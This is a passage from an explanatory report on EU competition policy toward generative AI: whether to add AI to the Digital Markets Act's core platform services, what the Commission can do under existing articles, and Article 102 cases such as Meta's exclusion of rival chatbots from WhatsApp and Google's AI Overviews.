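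ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* attributes such problems to the law's focus on established Big Tech platforms and warns that rules like these could soon become outdated. Hogan Lovells finds that none of the EU's main digital laws fully covers the risks of agents, chatbots and virtual assistants.

Applying Geradin's gateway idea to agents gives a clearer answer than applying the Annex. Someone who searches for shoes can choose among several shops, but someone who delegates the purchase to an agent may see only the shop it picked. If enough customers shop this way, a shop has to go through the agent to reach them, even if it has never built an app for the agent.

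## Should the DMA be amended to add generative AI?

In April 2026 the European Commission decided not to propose changes to the DMA's list of core platform services for now. The Commission can extend many of the gatekeepers' duties to AI without new legislation. Adding a new category is harder, because the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states vote, would both have to agree. Based on past experience, the change would take about four years to have any effect.

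None of Geradin's known proposals for the DMA concerns AI.

### What the Commission can do under the current law

Four procedures in the DMA could be useful for AI, and none of them lets the Commission add a category by itself.

| Procedure | What the Commission can do | Main limit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 17 | Designate a company that misses the thresholds | The service must fit one of the ten categories | Target of 12 months |
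| Article 19 | Investigate whether the law needs new services or duties | It ends in a report, which may include a proposal | 18 months |
| Articles 12 and 49 | Extend existing duties | It needs an Article 19 investigation first | Two to four months for objections |
| Article 53 | Review the whole law and propose amendments | Parliament and Council decide on them | Every three years |

Under Article 17, the European Commission could designate ChatGPT before it has had enough users for three years, if it counts as a search engine or a virtual assistant. The article also allows lighter treatment of an emerging gatekeeper, a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will. The Commission then imposes only the duties from a short list that are necessary to stop the company from entrenching itself by unfair means. The list includes letting users take their data elsewhere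 and opening an assistant's features to outside services, but not the ban on self-preferencing or the duty to share search data. The Commission had never used this option by April 2026.

Article 12 lets the Commission update the duties through a "delegated act", a rule it writes under powers the legislators gave it. The Commission can extend a duty from one core platform service to another, or to other users or types of data. It can also extend a duty that links two core platform services so that it applies between a core platform service and any other service of the same gatekeeper. Extending Article 5(8) this way would close the gap that may leave Google free to make Android users sign up for Gemini. Google would no doubt object that the legislators rejected a general ban on tying, but this change would be narrower, and Article 12 expressly allows changes of this kind.

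A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months. Either can extend that period by another two months. The Commission's power to adopt such acts runs until November 2027 and then renews automatically for five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

Bostoen and Krämer recommend changes of about this size in *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI*, a report for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include technology companies and regulators. They find the law "surprisingly well-suited" to the near-term risk that phone makers and other gatekeepers shut out rival AI agents, but they recommend two changes to the duties. The first would extend the sharing of search data to virtual assistants, and the second would add assistants to the services that a gatekeeper may not force on business users. The Commission could probably make both changes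 by delegated act. It has already made part of the first in its July decision on Google's search data, which lets providers of chatbots with search functions apply for the data.

One Article 19 investigation, into cloud computing, has been under way since November 2025, with a report due by May 2027. Its subjects include the bundling of services, access to data and unbalanced contracts. Cloud is already on the DMA's list of core platform services, so the question is whether the DMA's duties suit it. Many AI companies rent their computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so new cloud duties could help them before any AI category is added.

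### How a new category would become law

The Commission cannot use a delegated act to add generative AI to the list. The EU Treaties let legislators delegate only the non-essential elements of a law, and the list determines which businesses the DMA can regulate at all. The full procedure has four steps:

1. **Investigation.** The Commission opens an Article 19 investigation, on its own initiative or after a request from at least three member states. It must publish a report within 18 months.
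2. **Proposal.** The Commission can attach a proposal to amend the law. It may also decide that no change is necessary.
3. **Negotiation.** Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text. They have no deadline for the first reading. The original DMA took 23 months from proposal to entry into force.
4. **Designation.** Notification and designation take up to about four months, and the companies then have six months to comply.

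If the Commission opened an investigation in January 2027 and the negotiations took as long as they did for the original DMA, the first AI company would have to comply in about April 2031. The negotiations may well go faster, because an amendment that changes one item on a list is simpler than a new law. The Commission could also save 18 months by skipping the investigation, since Article 53 lets it propose legislation directly after a review, but it would have less evidence to show Parliament and the Council.

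Goehsl (2026), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, suggests another amendment, a general definition of a core platform service. It would cover agents that conclude contracts for consumers, which in Goehsl's view fit none of the ten categories. Legislators would not have to amend the list each time a new product appeared. The drawback is less legal certainty. A company can now check a fixed list and count its users to see whether it must notify the Commission, and a general definition would leave much more room for dispute about which services are covered.

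### What the first review decided

The Commission had to report on the DMA by 3 May 2026. It received 290 responses to a general consultation and 97 to a separate one on AI.

Many respondents to the AI consultation wanted strict enforcement of the existing duties, which they thought could deal with most problems caused by gatekeepers' AI. A large number wanted amendments, such as a new category covering AI models and chatbots, or a definition of search engines that names AI services. Some respondents also wanted gatekeepers to have to share chat histories and even model parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. A smaller group, which included gatekeepers, advised caution because the services were young and competition was strong. The Commission did not publish how many respondents took each position, so it is not known which had the most support.

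About 35% of those respondents declared an affiliation with a gatekeeper. Affiliations included ordinary commercial links, such as licensing a gatekeeper's software or using its cloud. Companies with such links may well want protection from the gatekeeper, so the figure does not measure lobbying.

The European Commission left the list unchanged mainly because the duties had applied for just over two years, which it considered too short to justify new legislation. That is a good reason not to rewrite duties whose effects are only beginning to appear, but a weaker reason not to add a service, since more experience with app stores will not show whether businesses depend on chatbots.

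The Commission promised to assess "as a matter of priority" whether it needs an Article 19 investigation into adding AI services to the DMA and updating the duties, but set no date. Hirst (2026), in *AI chatbots, Google's AI overviews are on the radar*, interprets the documents as showing that officials are considering changes to cover chatbots and new duties tailored to them. The next full review is due in 2029, but an Article 19 investigation could start at any time.

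### The arguments over a new category

In *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023), Ayşe Gizem Yaşar and her coauthors proposed listing certain AI software as a new category of core platform service, treating certain developers as gatekeepers and checking that the duties suit generative AI. *Integration of Generative AI in the Digital Markets Act* reaches a similar conclusion, because the law can give only limited protection without an explicit category. Open Future's *Our submission to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (2025) also asks for an extension. Open Future is a think tank with no product to sell, but it campaigns for openly shared data and knowledge.

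Adding a generative AI category to the DMA would achieve less today than it seemed it would in 2023. A chatbot that searches the web or operates other services can already fit an existing category. The clearest gains would come from covering chatbots that only write text, access to foundation models, and agents that use ordinary websites. Legislators would also have to rewrite some duties, because the duties to share search data and to give fair access apply only to the services they name.

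News publishers want traffic or payment from the companies that summarise their articles. In the consultation, they asked for the self-preferencing ban to cover AI explicitly. Adding a generative AI category would do little for their complaint about Google's AI Overviews, because the DMA already covers AI Overviews as part of Google Search. But no DMA duty clearly deals with the use of publishers' content. Two think tanks, Interface and the Institute for Public Policy Research, concluded that competition enforcement is the most effective way to constrain Google, according to MLex's *EU, UK digital rules fall short on AI overviews risks* (2026).

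Opposition to amending the DMA to add generative AI comes largely from organisations with links to the companies concerned. *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'* (Peters, 2026) presents a study that recommends using existing competition law instead. Its publisher, CCIA, is an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. ICLE, which has received funding from Google, also prefers case-by-case enforcement. Under competition law the Commission has to prove dominance and abuse each time, which suits a large company better than fixed duties do.

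That doesn't make their arguments wrong. The "taxonomy trap" is a real difficulty for a law built on categories, because someone has to decide where each AI product belongs, and the products keep changing. ICLE objects to treating AI as a single service and wants enforcers to ask who the consumers are, what the product is, and what could replace it.

But legislators could define a new category by what a chatbot does, as they did with virtual assistants, rather than calling it "AI". The Commission would still have to name a particular product in each designation. The definition of virtual assistants predates ChatGPT but still fits a version of ChatGPT that runs other companies' apps. The objection is much stronger against the respondents who want one category for both models and chatbots. Model makers sell to developers, while chatbot makers sell mostly to the public, so a single way of counting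 users would probably work badly for one of them.

ICLE also argues that start-ups lead in generative AI and that the market leaders can hardly be called gatekeepers. If so, a new category would not harm them, because adding a service to the DMA's list does not in itself designate any company as a gatekeeper. Cloud computing and virtual assistants have been on the list from the start, and by April 2026 the Commission had not designated any company for either. Geradin's gateway idea would not exempt a company for being young, but it supports ICLE's argument where businesses can easily reach their customers without the chatbot.

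Others think it is too early. Olivier Guersent, then the EU's top competition official, took this view in an interview reported in MLex's *AI platform market too new to class services as gatekeepers*. But amendments are slow, which weakens his point. If the Commission waits until businesses clearly depend on chatbots, the duties will arrive about four years later. Acting early also has a drawback, because legislators would be writing a definition in 2028 or 2029 for products sold in 2031. An Article 19 investigation seems a sensible first step, because it would gather evidence without committing anyone to a category.

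### Is competition law enough?

Article 102 applies to dominant companies in any sector, so the Commission can use it against a dominant AI company without fitting its service into a listed category. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that regulators in the EU and the United States are investigating the risk that companies will monopolise key parts of the AI industry. A dispute over AI assistants on WhatsApp is the best test so far of what Article 102 can do.

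Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, recalled in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that until January 2026 people could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp and has its own assistant, announced a policy to end this. The policy barred AI providers from WhatsApp's tool for businesses if AI was the main service they offered, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy* (2025). A shop could still use AI to answer its customers.

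The Commission opened an investigation on 4 December 2025, but national authorities were quicker to intervene. After Italy's competition authority stepped in, Meta let rival assistants stay on WhatsApp there while blocking them elsewhere (TLT's *AI chatbots and competition law*). Brazil's authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms on 12 January 2026. On 9 February the Commission sent Meta formal objections and warned that it would impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Hit by EU Warning to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (2026)). Meta then replaced the ban with fees.

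On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days. It was the first such order since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026), and Meta said it would appeal. In the full decision, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored real access. The old terms can apply for up to three years, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

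Six months from opening a case to an order is very fast for competition law. Two days after the order, Poke announced its return to WhatsApp in Europe (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026, *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action*). But by then rivals had been shut out or had faced fees for about five months, a long time for a start-up. Such orders are also rare because the Commission has to show both an apparent breach and a risk of serious and irreparable harm. The main investigation has no deadline (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*).

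The DMA has not been faster. The Commission fined Google in July 2026 (Law360, *Google Fined €890M By EU For Restricting Competition*), 16 months after its preliminary findings. The DMA's advantage should be that many companies comply without a case and that a duty binds every gatekeeper providing the service in question, whereas the WhatsApp order binds only Meta. The order also does not settle the long-term price of access, since Poke told MLex that it would accept "reasonable" charges.

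WhatsApp has been a designated service since 2023, but the Commission turned to Article 102, probably because no DMA duty clearly covers what Meta did. The duty of fair access does not extend to messaging services, and the rules on messaging concern exchanging messages with rival apps. A generative AI category would not have helped, because the company that had to change its conduct was the owner of the messaging service. A useful change would have been to extend the fair-access duty to messaging, which the Commission could do by delegated act.

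The Commission's other Article 102 case on AI, opened on 9 December 2025, concerns Google's use of online content for AI. Publishers have asked for interim measures here too. In *Complaint & Request that the EU & CMA to Take Interim Measures* (2026), the British legal campaign group Foxglove, the Independent Publishers Alliance and the Movement for an Open Web ask EU and British authorities to stop Google from using web content in AI Overviews without offering an opt-out.

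Copyright law may give publishers a right of refusal before the competition case ends. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, proposed that Gemini's summaries of news articles fall within press publishers' exclusive rights. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition scholar Schrepel (2026) objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain, when no competition authority has found that they can. A publisher that needs Google's traffic may not dare to refuse, and only the competition case deals with that dependence.
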